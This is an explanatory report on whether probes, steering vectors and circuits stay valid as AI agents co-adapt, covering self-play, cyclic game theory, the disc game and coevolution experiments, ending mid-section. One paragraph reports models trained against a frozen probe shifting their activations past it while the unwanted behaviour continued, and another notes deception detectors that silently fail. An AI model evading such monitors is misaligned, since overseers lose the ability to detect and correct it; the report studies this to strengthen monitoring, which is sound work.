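# Do interpretability findings hold when AI agents train against and alongside each other?

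## What it means for an interpretability finding to survive

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it reaches its outputs. Developers set up a training process that automatically adjusts millions or billions of weights (the strengths of the connections between the network's units). This produces a working network, but nobody knows quite how it works. Interpretability researchers look for parts of the network that a person can name, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text is in French.

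Many AI agents train together by competing, bargaining, or passing messages, and each one changes as the others do. A finding about one agent can stop holding because its network has changed, or because its opponents now lead it into situations the researcher never examined. This matters most when people want to use the finding for safety. A detector for deceptive reasoning is of little use if it stops working after another month of training and nobody notices.

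Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed monitoring each agent with probes during training to see when capabilities appear and disappear. Nobody seems to have fixed a probe or a steering vector early on and followed it through a long stretch of joint learning. The evidence has to come from related experiments, which measure different things, so this section first sets out what "survive" could mean.

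### What researchers find inside a network

For example, a network that plays a simple form of poker receives its cards and the betting so far, and chooses to fold, call or raise. Before it chooses, each of its layers turns this input into a list of numbers, called activations. You can picture the list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

A feature is a pattern in those activations, often a direction, that represents something a person can name. In the poker network, strong hands might lie further along some direction than weak ones. The idea that networks store concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports considerable support for the claim that some concepts are stored this way, but also reports that in some models not all of them are.

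A researcher can find the direction by fitting a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from activations. For example, the researcher can deal ten thousand hands, record the activations, label each hand strong or weak, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups. But a probe for a property of words can score well merely by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that *control tasks* guard against this by giving word types random labels and checking how well a probe learns them. If it learns the random labels as easily as the real concept, the original score is weak evidence that the activations represent the concept.

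Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. On the poker network, it might produce an entry that is active when the player is one card short of a flush. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a dictionary of 16 million entries, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the SAE's training data. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked a good entry for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one. This is a drawback for studying agents that learn together, because their data keeps changing.

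A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour in an intended way. For example, they can subtract a network's average activation on weak poker hands from its average on strong ones. If they add the difference while the network holds a weak hand, it may start raising. This tests whether the activation pattern influences the network's behaviour, which a probe cannot test.

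A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out one task, such as comparing the hand with the size of the bet. Researchers usually look for one by activation patching: they copy activations from one input into the network's run on another and see which of them change the output. They then test whether the circuit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, whether it contains parts it does not need, and whether it leaves out parts that matter. Even a circuit that does well on these tests may describe only the average case. Sharkey and colleagues point to work in which circuits matched a network's average performance on a task but approximated the network poorly on individual inputs.

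### Agents that learn together

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its weights to earn more. In self-play, the agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself. If the poker network learns to bluff, so does its copy, and calling bluffs begins to earn more reward.

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes the many versions of self-play in terms of a stored set of policies (a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions) and two decisions: which stored policies the agent meets in the next game, and which policies enter or leave the set. In the "naive" version, every player uses the newest policy. Other versions keep an opponent archive of checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training, and bring them back as opponents.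 The team of agents that mastered the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past selves.

In population training, several distinct agents train against or alongside one another. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II, trained partly against "exploiters", agents meant to find and exploit the weaknesses of particular other agents.

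Co-adaptation, the broader term, means that two or more agents learn at the same time, each changing the conditions under which the others learn. In hide-and-seek, an example in the survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a better seeker makes the hider's problem harder, and a better hider makes the seeker's problem harder. The agents need not be opponents. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studies a language model split into two roles, a proposer that learns to write problems at the edge of a solver's ability and a solver that learns from them. *IB-RL* (2026) trains two separate dialogue agents with conflicting goals and examines whether what they learn carries over to anyone outside the pair. A common way to check this is cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together.

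*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic difficulty for an agent that trains with others. The other agents are part of its environment, so the environment appears to change as they learn. The changes may even be circular, with old strategies coming back into favour. Interpretability researchers face a second difficulty, because the agent they are studying may be learning too.

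### New inputs, new weights, or another network altogether

Suppose first that the poker network has stopped learning and only its opponents continue. Its weights are fixed, so a given hand with a given betting history produces exactly the same activations as before, and anything a researcher measured on those inputs still holds. But the opponents may now raise in spots where they used to fold, and the network then receives inputs that were rare or absent when the researcher fitted the probe. Any failure here comes from these new inputs, and it can still be serious. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of probes that failed and steering vectors that lost their calibration on unfamiliar data. The same reasoning applies to a language model with fixed weights. It may act quite differently after a hundred messages from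 a new partner, but those messages are part of its input.

If the network keeps learning, the same hand of cards can produce different activations later in training. This change in how a network encodes the same input is called representation drift. Under co-adaptation, drift and new inputs usually occur together, so a drop in a probe's score does not show which one caused it.

Two fairly simple tests can separate the effects of changing weights from those of changing inputs. In the first, researchers run a fixed set of positions through each new checkpoint, so any change in the activations comes from the weights. In the second, they run positions from the latest games through the old checkpoint, so any change in the probe's accuracy comes from the inputs. An experiment that tests only the newest network on the newest games mixes the two effects.

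There is no reason to expect two poker networks trained separately from different random weights to represent "strong hand" along the same direction. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so a probe trained on one network should do little better than guessing on the other, even if both represent the concept well. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence about drift. Testing whether the same *kind* of feature appears in both networks requires training a new probe on each.

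*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. In a follow-up that extended the shared training to 50,000 updates, their behaviour converged but their internal representations did not. If members of a population started separately, they should probably count as separate runs, even when they play similarly.

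### Four tests of survival

In the *frozen-probe test*, a researcher fits a classifier to detect a concept in one checkpoint's activations, then checks whether it still works, unchanged, on later checkpoints. This is the relevant test for anyone who installs a probe as a monitor and leaves it running.

The *refitted-probe test* checks whether a new probe of the same kind, fitted at each checkpoint, can still decode the concept. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use both frozen and refitted probes. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information is still available, but in a form the frozen probe cannot use. If both fail, the network may have lost the information or may encode it in a way that a flat boundary cannot capture. A refitted probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The poker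 network's input includes the cards, so a new probe might recover hand strength from traces of the input that the network never uses.

A finding passes the *intervention test* if the same change to the network's internals still has the same effect on its actions. We test a steering direction by adding the same vector at the same strength, and a circuit by disabling the same components and checking that the same skill gets worse.

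A finding passes the *meaning test* if it still has the same significance for outcomes or for safety. Suppose a direction makes an agent share what it knows. Sharing is cooperative when the agent's partners share in return, but it becomes a vulnerability once one of them has learned to exploit it, even though the direction and its effect on the agent's actions can be the same in both cases.

These tests need different kinds of evidence. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with the ladder of causation, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. Observing that a layer's activations predict refusal shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer. Changing the activations and seeing more refusals is a stronger result, because it shows that the change has this effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that anyone has found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will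 hold up against new attacks. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Claims that a finding "persists" through training can be misread in the same way. For example, a reader who learns that a refitted probe succeeds may conclude that the old steering vector still works.

### A worked example

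Let the concept *c* be +1 for a strong hand and −1 for a weak one, with both equally common. The network stores it along a direction *u* of length 1, so the activation is

h = c·u + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. The probe measures how far *h* lies along *u* and answers "strong" if the result is above zero. The two groups sit at +1 and −1, each two standard deviations from the boundary, and the probe is right about 98% of the time.

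If further training rotates the direction by an angle θ, the group means along the old direction move to +cos θ and −cos θ, while the noise stays the same. The frozen probe's accuracy becomes Φ(2 cos θ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A probe refitted to the new direction keeps its original accuracy.

The same example extends to steering if we assume that the rest of the network has adjusted to the rotation and treats a hand as strong when the activation is above zero along the new direction. A researcher adds the old steering vector, 2*u*, to the activations for weak hands. Before the rotation, this made the network treat nearly all of them as strong.

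| Rotation | Frozen probe correct | Refitted probe correct | Weak hands treated as strong after old steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 60° | 84% | 98% | 50% |
| 90° | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| 120° | 16% | 98% | under 0.01% |

At 60 degrees the frozen probe still looks usable, but the steering vector already fails on half of the hands. At 90 degrees the probe is at chance and the vector has no effect, since the remaining 2% are hands that the network would have misjudged anyway. In the last row the probe scores 16%, far below chance, so it still carries information, but with the sign reversed. The steering vector now pushes the network away from the behaviour it previously induced.

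A probe can also break without rotation, for example if every activation shifts by −2 along the original direction. Strong hands are then centered at −1 and weak hands at −3, so the frozen probe classifies nearly every hand as weak. It is right about almost all the weak hands and about 2% of the strong ones, for an overall accuracy of 51%. Moving its threshold from 0 to −2 restores accuracy to 98%. If the rest of the network has adjusted to the shift, the old steering vector still works exactly as before, so the finding fails the frozen-probe test but passes the intervention test.

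The choice of measure matters too. Many studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), for example, uses it as the main measure. In the shifted example, every score has fallen by the same amount, so the AUC stays above 99%, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would have stopped working.

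Real networks rotate and shift in roughly this way. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained against a frozen probe moved their activations across its boundary, while the unwanted behaviour continued and new probes could still detect it. But the toy example leaves out two things. First, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), rotation alone accounted for about half of the drift, and the rest involved stretching or skewing of the space. Second, refitted probes can also get worse. In one run that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed, the frozen probe fell from 86% to 71% and the refitted one from 86% to 79%.

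### Passing one test and failing another

The tests can disagree even in a network whose weights are fixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small example. Let the correct answer *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the network's final state equal *Z*, and let its scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and *Z* − 2, respectively. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the final state still gives the correct answer whenever the network is wrong.

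In trained networks, too, the information a probe can decode may differ from the information that affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Probe accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to which layers affected the answer.

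A probe's weights also don't show which features the network relies on. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to break down a truthfulness probe and found that the features best aligned with the probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour. If that holds for a single checkpoint, a frozen probe that stays accurate through a thousand rounds of play is weak evidence that a steering vector built from it still has the same effect.

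Interventions also need checking. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a language model's answers that failed a check on the apparatus, so it treats the result as uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion either way. Similarly, if a steering vector stops working late in training, the cause could be a change in the network or just a vector that no longer suits it.

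The meaning test is the easiest to overlook because a finding can fail it while every internal measurement stays the same. Suppose the poker network's weights are frozen, and it bets one chip into a one-chip pot with a hopeless hand, losing that chip whenever the opponent calls. If opponents fold 60% of the time, the bluff earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 chips on average. If the opponents then learn to fold only 40% of the time, the same bluff loses 0.2 chips on average. The probe still gives the same readings on those hands, and the steering vector still makes the network bluff. But if a researcher had labelled the direction "profitable aggression", that label would now be wrong, solely because the opponents changed.

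Performance in real games can similarly depend on the opponent. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game under several recipes. One recipe changed how often an agent practised against fixed outsiders rather than copies of itself. It did best against four outside opponents (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models) but was one of the weakest against the other trained agents. Whether a feature behind that style of play counts as a strength therefore depends on which opponents the agent faces.

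## What game theory predicts about cycling strategies

An agent's success depends more on its opponent in some games than in others. A faster sprinter beats a slower one no matter who else is racing, but rock beats only scissors. Game theorists have formalized this difference, which helps explain why some agents that train against each other keep improving while others return to strategies they had abandoned.

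### Transitive and cyclic games

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game as a function φ(v, w) that gives agent v's payoff against agent w, where each agent could be, for example, the weights of a neural network. The theory covers two-player games that are symmetric (both players have the same strategies available) and zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

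They call a game transitive if every agent has a rating *f* and the payoff is simply the difference in ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

In a transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them by the same amount. In a cyclic game, each agent's payoffs average to zero over all possible opponents, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others.

Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every game of this type is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, and most games have some of both. An agent's rating is its average payoff against all the agents. When two agents play, the difference between their ratings is the transitive part of the payoff, and the rest is the cyclic part.

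Suppose there are three agents, and the payoff is the share of games won minus the share lost. A beats B by 85% to 15%, a payoff of 0.7. B beats C by the same margin, but C beats A by 55% to 45%, a payoff of 0.1. If each agent's rating is its average payoff against all three agents, counting zero against itself, the ratings are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. A has the highest rating but loses to C, which has the lowest. If the ratings alone determined the payoffs, A would beat B by 0.2, B would beat C by 0.2, and A would beat C by 0.4. Subtracting these payoffs from the actual ones leaves a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.5.

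If the cyclic part had been 0.3 instead of 0.5, A would have beaten C by 0.1, and there would have been no cycle in who beats whom. Many researchers therefore use "transitive" more loosely, to mean only that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The rest of this section uses the looser sense.

The split also depends on which agents are in the table. If we leave out C, A just looks better than B. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes several competing ways to calculate the split, so a figure for how transitive a game is means little unless we know which method produced it.

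### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game, in which a strategy is a point in a disc, given by two coordinates. The payoff is

φ(v, w) = v′Ωw, with Ω = [[0, −1], [1, 0]],

where v′ is *v* written as a row. Multiplied out, this is v₂w₁ − v₁w₂. (The paper prints the multiplied-out version with the signs reversed, which would only make the cycle run the other way.) For two strategies on a circle of radius 1, at angles α and β, the payoff to the first is sin(α − β). A strategy therefore beats those up to 180° behind it, counting anticlockwise, and loses to those up to 180° ahead. If we put rock at 0°, paper at 120° and scissors at 240°, we get the usual game, with each winner earning about 0.87.

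Suppose an agent learns by following the gradient, the direction in which its payoff rises fastest. Against a fixed opponent *w*, the payoff is *v* · Ω*w*, so the gradient is Ω*w*, the opponent's position turned 90° anticlockwise. In self-play *w* equals *v*, so the agent moves along Ω*v*, at right angles to the line from the centre to its own position. With very small steps it circles the centre at a constant distance, and with larger steps it also drifts outwards until it reaches the edge of the disc.

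Every step looks like an improvement when the new strategy plays the old one. With step size η, the new strategy's payoff is η times the squared distance from the centre, which is always positive. Suppose each round of training moves the strategy 30° around the circle of radius 1. Each checkpoint then beats the previous one by 0.5. Checkpoint 3 beats checkpoint 0 by 1, checkpoint 6 draws with it, checkpoint 9 loses to it by 1, and checkpoint 12 is identical to it. A developer who tests each checkpoint only against its predecessor would therefore see twelve improvements in a row despite no net change in the agent.

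Testing against a few recent checkpoints may not reveal a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, proved that, borderline cases aside, the disc game among any set of players is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. It is cyclic if the polygon around the players contains the centre of the disc. Checkpoints at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° are therefore perfectly ranked, each beating all earlier ones, but adding a checkpoint at 240° creates a cycle. Neighbouring checkpoints may appear transitive in other games too. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, showed that when payoffs vary smoothly, groups of increasingly similar agents approach a perfect hierarchy in expectation.

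Learning rules other than the plain gradient can also cycle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, for a broad family of these rules in zero-sum games, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

But some update rules stop the cycling. Suppose each update in the disc game also pulls the agent towards the centre, a tenth as strongly as it pushes the agent sideways. With small steps, each lap then leaves the agent at about 53% of its previous distance from the centre, so it spirals in towards the one strategy that nothing can beat. Several methods for large games work in a similar way. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes one that pulls the agent towards a policy that chooses at random. *GARIP* (2026) uses a running average as the target, and found an advantage only where ordinary self-play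 cycles. Whether an agent cycles therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

### A fixed nudge against a moving opponent

The disc game can also illustrate what may go wrong with steering. This application is original to this report. Balduzzi and colleagues do not discuss steering, and a point in the disc represents a whole strategy, not a pattern of activations.

Suppose an intervention always adds u = (1, 0) to the agent's strategy *v*, and the disc is large enough to contain the result. The opponent is at angle θ on the circle of radius 1. The intervention changes the agent's payoff by

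(v + u)′Ωw − v′Ωw = u′Ωw = −sin θ.

The agent's own strategy has dropped out of the formula, so only the opponent's position matters.

| Opponent's angle | Change in the agent's strategy | Change in its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 90° | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 180° | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 270° | (1, 0) | +1 |

If the opponent moves around the circle at a steady speed, the intervention's average effect over a lap is zero. But a researcher who collected data only while the opponent travelled from 180° to 360° would measure an average gain of about 0.64, and over the next half-lap the same intervention would produce an average loss of about 0.64. The intervention changes the agent's strategy in exactly the same way in both halves, so it passes the intervention test but fails the meaning test.

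The researcher could instead recalculate the nudge for each opponent, pointing it 90° ahead of the opponent's position. This would add 1 to the payoff every time, as long as the researcher knows where the opponent is.

The nudge's gains and losses cancel exactly because the game is purely cyclic. If the game also rewards skill, and the nudge adds a constant amount *s* of it, the payoff changes by s − sin θ. When *s* is 0.5, the nudge helps by 0.5 on average, but it still does harm while the opponent is between 30° and 150°, a third of the lap. When *s* is greater than 1, it always helps. How much a finding's value varies with the opponent therefore depends on the size of the cyclic part of the game relative to the transitive part, which rewards skill, at the skill level the agents have reached.

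### The spinning-top hypothesis

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the strategies in games that people like to play form the shape of an upright spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how much cycling there is among strategies of that skill. The shape is widest around the middle and narrows towards both ends, with the best strategies at the upper end and the few strategies that lose to everything at the lower end.

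Their reasoning starts with what makes a game enjoyable. People want practice to help them win, which requires a strong transitive part, where better players reliably beat weaker ones. They also want a variety of styles that work against some opponents and not others. An intermediate chess player, for example, might have an opening that works well against some rivals and badly against others. The strongest players have fewer such weaknesses, so skill decides more of their games.

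Czarnecki and colleagues proved that very long cycles of strategies exist. In many games, players can pass information to each other through their moves before the result is settled. If each player can send *n* bits, about 2ⁿ strategies can be constructed with any chosen pattern of wins and losses. Each strategy has a number, which the player encodes in the opening moves. Once the players have read each other's numbers, they look up in a table which strategy should win and play to produce that result. If the table describes one giant cycle, the strategies form that cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

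These strategies are strange because they lose on purpose half the time. The proof gives no reason to think that a learning agent would learn anything like them, and it does not show that cycles become rarer near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the shape experimentally.

They measured the width with Nash clustering. In these games, a Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies that no other strategy beats on average. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, "forfeit", that lost to the other three. The equilibrium would mix rock, paper and scissors equally, so those three would form the first cluster. With them removed, forfeit would form a second cluster by itself. In a larger game, you repeat this until no strategies are left. The clusters run from strongest to weakest, and the number of strategies in each one measures the amount of cycling at that level.

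They applied this to nine real games. For the games available in a standard software library, they made about 1,000 agents per game by running search programs at different depths and with different random seeds, including some agents that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. The real games had the expected shape, with the largest clusters at middle skill levels, but some games that theorists invented did not. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among several areas and try to win most of them, the clusters kept growing as skill increased.

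A simulation on the same payoff tables suggests how the shape affects training. It began with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Large enough populations reached the best strategy in almost every real game, but no population size was enough in the disc game.

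The main weakness of the evidence is that 1,000 search programs may not represent the possible strategies well. Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently. Programs that search deeply will often find the same good moves, so some of the narrowing near the top could come from how the agents were made.

### Chess and other games that people play

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in human play. They used more than a billion game records from the online chess sites Lichess and FICS, and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month so that busy months wouldn't dominate. They sorted players into bins by Elo rating and treated each bin as a single strategy. The payoff between two bins was the average result of games between their members, with each side playing both white and black.

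Both measures of cycling, the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles passing through each bin, peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on both sites. A repeat of the population simulation converged for populations of 50 or more.

This is weaker evidence than the amount of data suggests. Each bin contains thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle between bins does not show that any three players form a cycle. Neighbouring bins should score almost evenly against each other, so small random errors can decide which one "beats" the other, and a narrow win counts as much as a large one when three-way cycles are counted. Where the sample had no games between two bins, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result predicted by Elo ratings, and those predictions can never form a cycle by themselves. If these gaps were more common at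 very high and very low ratings, where there are fewer players, this would make the two ends look more transitive than they are.

Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles explain why many players get stuck at these ratings, because there are so many styles to learn to beat. Their evidence is that most players are in the same range. But online sites give newcomers a fixed starting rating, which would put many players in the middle anyway.

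Bertrand and colleagues compared individual players, which avoids the problem with bins. They used 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 faced one rated at least 2200, and looked for the largest component of the payoffs. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, that component was fully transitive. It looked less transitive with fewer games per pair, which suggests that some apparent cycles are noise. Professional StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games between them. The chess result fits a top that is narrow near the tip, but the data cover only strong players, so they cannot show the wide middle.

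Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) also provide a small piece of evidence from neural networks in *JiangJun*. They found the spinning-top shape in over 10,000 human games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), using much the same method as Sanjaya and colleagues. They then took three successive agents from self-play and reported that these formed a cycle, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. The cycle depends on the 54% result, which could easily be chance because the standard error with 100 games is about 5 percentage points.

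### Cycling strategies in a neural network

Suppose a network's strategy really does go round in a cycle. It doesn't follow that its features do.

The theory cannot settle this because it leaves out everything inside the agent. Balduzzi and colleagues call their approach a strict form of behaviourism, in which an agent is all that it can do. Two networks that get the same payoffs against every opponent count as the same agent, even if their activations differ. This distinction disappears in the disc game, where an agent's strategy and its parameters are the same two numbers, so an agent that returns to an old strategy also returns to its old parameters. In a network with millions of weights, a vast number of settings produce the same play, so the agent can return to an old strategy with different weights.

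One network can also hold several strategies at once. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network that receives the state of the game and an extra input describing the mixture of opponents to prepare for. On rock-paper-scissors, ordinary self-play cycled indefinitely, but this network learned all three pure strategies, and changing only the extra input switched it between them. An observer who saw only its moves might conclude that the network was being retrained from rock to paper to scissors, even though its weights had not changed.

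Liu and colleagues also tested whether the parts of a network that learned these strategies could help new agents learn. They used a harder version of the game, in which players walk around a grid collecting rocks, papers and scissores while trying to work out what the opponent has collected. They trained new agents to beat fixed mixtures of two, four or seven policies from an earlier run. Some agents started from random weights, while others started with that run's encoder (the part that processes what the agent sees) and memory. Against the mixture of two policies, the agents with random weights learned more slowly but still succeeded. Against the mixtures of four and seven, they failed even after long training, while the agents with inherited parts succeeded.

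This makes it plausible that some internal features stay useful across a whole cycle of strategies. The evidence is indirect, though, because Liu and colleagues measured performance and did not examine the features. Part of a network can be a good starting point for further learning even if that learning then changes it considerably.

Suppose the opponents of the poker network from the previous section alternate between folding too often and calling too often, so that it learns to bluff more, then less, then more again. Training might do this by adjusting a single number that sets how readily the network bets with a weak hand. The direction for "strong hand" would then stay the same, and a frozen probe would keep working. Alternatively, each swing might rewrite much of the network, including that direction. Both cases would produce the same bluffs and the same payoff tables.

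Game theory is compatible with all of these cases, but an experiment could tell them apart by following a network through several strategy cycles and testing a frozen probe on the same set of hands at every checkpoint. If the probe's accuracy stays level, the network is probably changing something other than the representation the probe reads. If accuracy falls and then recovers each time the old strategy returns, the representation is cycling with the strategy. If accuracy keeps falling from one cycle to the next, the network is reaching the same strategy by new internal means each time.

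The experimenter would first have to find a network whose strategy cycles during training, and the rules of the game aren't enough to predict this. In *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games*, Richter (2018) distinguishes static intransitivity, a property of the game, from dynamic intransitivity, in which each generation beats the one before it but not necessarily the one before that. Rock-paper-scissors always has static intransitivity, but whether training also cycles depends on the learning rule, which opponents the agent meets, and perhaps how skilled it already is. The length of the cycle also matters, because a probe that only has to work for a month may never be affected by a cycle that takes a year.

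Most of these results also apply only to symmetric, zero-sum games between two players. Balduzzi and colleagues leave out games where the two sides have different roles, such as predator and prey or problem-setter and solver, because these are much harder to analyse. The prediction of a cycle also doesn't apply to agents that cooperate. It relies on every gain bringing a loss elsewhere, but an agent that gets better at helping its partner doesn't make the partner worse off.

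## Experiments on populations that evolve against each other

Researchers were looking for cycles in training long before language models existed. In the mid-1990s, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, each controlled by a small neural network, and needed to know whether either side was improving. They couldn't tell from the catch rate, because it may stay the same when both sides improve, just as it would if neither had changed.

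In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed saving the best individual from every generation and playing it against its opponents' ancestors after the run. The results are shaded on a grid called a CIAO plot, short for "current individual versus ancestral opponent". If pursuers improve steadily, a pursuer beats old evaders by more than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly from one side of the grid to the other. If the populations cycle regularly, a pursuer beats evaders from some past generations and loses to those from others, in a repeating pattern that appears as diagonal stripes.

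Real grids are messier. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) counted 22 published grids. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed little pattern, and ten were a patchwork of rectangles resembling tartan cloth, but none had regular stripes. They then evolved populations that played rock-paper-scissors, and found that irregular cycling and random drift can both produce a tartan grid. Telling the two apart requires looking at what the players did, for example by marking every generation in which one side's best player mostly chose paper. In the simplest version of the experiment, the populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations.

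In *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001), Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack reduced coevolution to three "number games". Players of these games can cycle, as in the disc game, so Watson and Pollack distinguished a player's perceived performance, which depends on its current opponents, from its performance on an external measure.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) make a finer distinction. Agents make local progress if they do better against current opponents, historical progress if they do better against past ones, and global progress if they do better against new ones. Simione and Nolfi reported that earlier experiments had shown no long-term global progress and had most often produced cycles in which similar strategies disappeared and came back. But some of the evidence for these cycles is weak, because one of the three works they cite for them, Nolfi and Floreano (1998), is among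 those that Cartlidge and Bullock list as having interpreted tartan grids as cycling.

### Arms races, cycles and convergence

In an arms race, each side keeps gaining abilities that the other must learn to counter, so newer agents beat older opponents. In a cycle, agents return to strategies they had abandoned earlier in training. Convergence means either that behaviour stops changing within a single run or that separate runs produce agents that play alike.

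An agent's win rate against its current opponents can hover around 50% in all of these cases. Other measurements do distinguish them, at least when only one process is going on:

| | Newest agent against older opponents | Newest agent against outsiders | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Wins, usually by more against the oldest | Often improves, but need not | Keeps changing |
| Cycle | Beats some generations and loses to others | Rises and falls | Returns to earlier strategies |
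| Convergence | Results change less with each checkpoint | Levels off | Settles within a run, or becomes similar across runs |

An arms race can also stall in a way that looks like a decisive victory from the outside. Cartlidge and Bullock describe "disengagement", in which one population gets so far ahead that all its opponents lose. Selection then no longer favors the better losers over the worse ones, so the losing side stops improving even if a good counterstrategy exists.

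### Opponent archives

Keeping some old opponents in training is an obvious remedy for an agent that forgets how to beat them. Hernandez and colleagues tested this using agents that played ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors per game, with a memory of the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and played every pair against each other 30 times.

When the agent trained only against its latest version, it learned to beat that version but cycled between winning and losing against older ones. When it trained against opponents drawn at random from the whole archive of past versions, most checkpoints beat their predecessors and lost to their successors, which is close to the ideal pattern for an arms race. When the opponents came only from the newer half of the archive, the agent usually beat them but lost to those just older than the cut-off. Sampling from the whole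 archive but strongly favouring recent opponents also led to cycling, so storing old opponents only helps if the agent keeps training against them.

This evidence comes from one run per method, although Hernandez and colleagues describe the runs as typical. With 30 games per pair, the standard error of a win rate is about 9 percentage points, so the broad patterns are more reliable than any single result.

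They also compared whole sets of checkpoints, letting each side choose the best mixture from its own set. The runs ended up roughly equal, with the set from naive self-play doing slightly better than the set from full-archive training. They attribute this to naive self-play quickly passing through rock, paper and scissors, which can be combined to make almost any other strategy. Training against the archive improved individual agents' records against their own past but didn't produce a stronger set of agents.

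Archives may help interpretability because they keep old situations in the training data. If a poker network still has to beat opponents who fold too often, training may preserve its ability to recognise the situations they create. That could help a refitted probe, though not necessarily a frozen one. This is a guess, because Hernandez and colleagues measured only how the agents played.

### Digital Red Queen

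According to the Red Queen hypothesis in evolutionary biology, species must keep adapting just to keep up with competitors that are also adapting. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026) studied this process in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Short programs called warriors share one computer memory, and the last one running wins.

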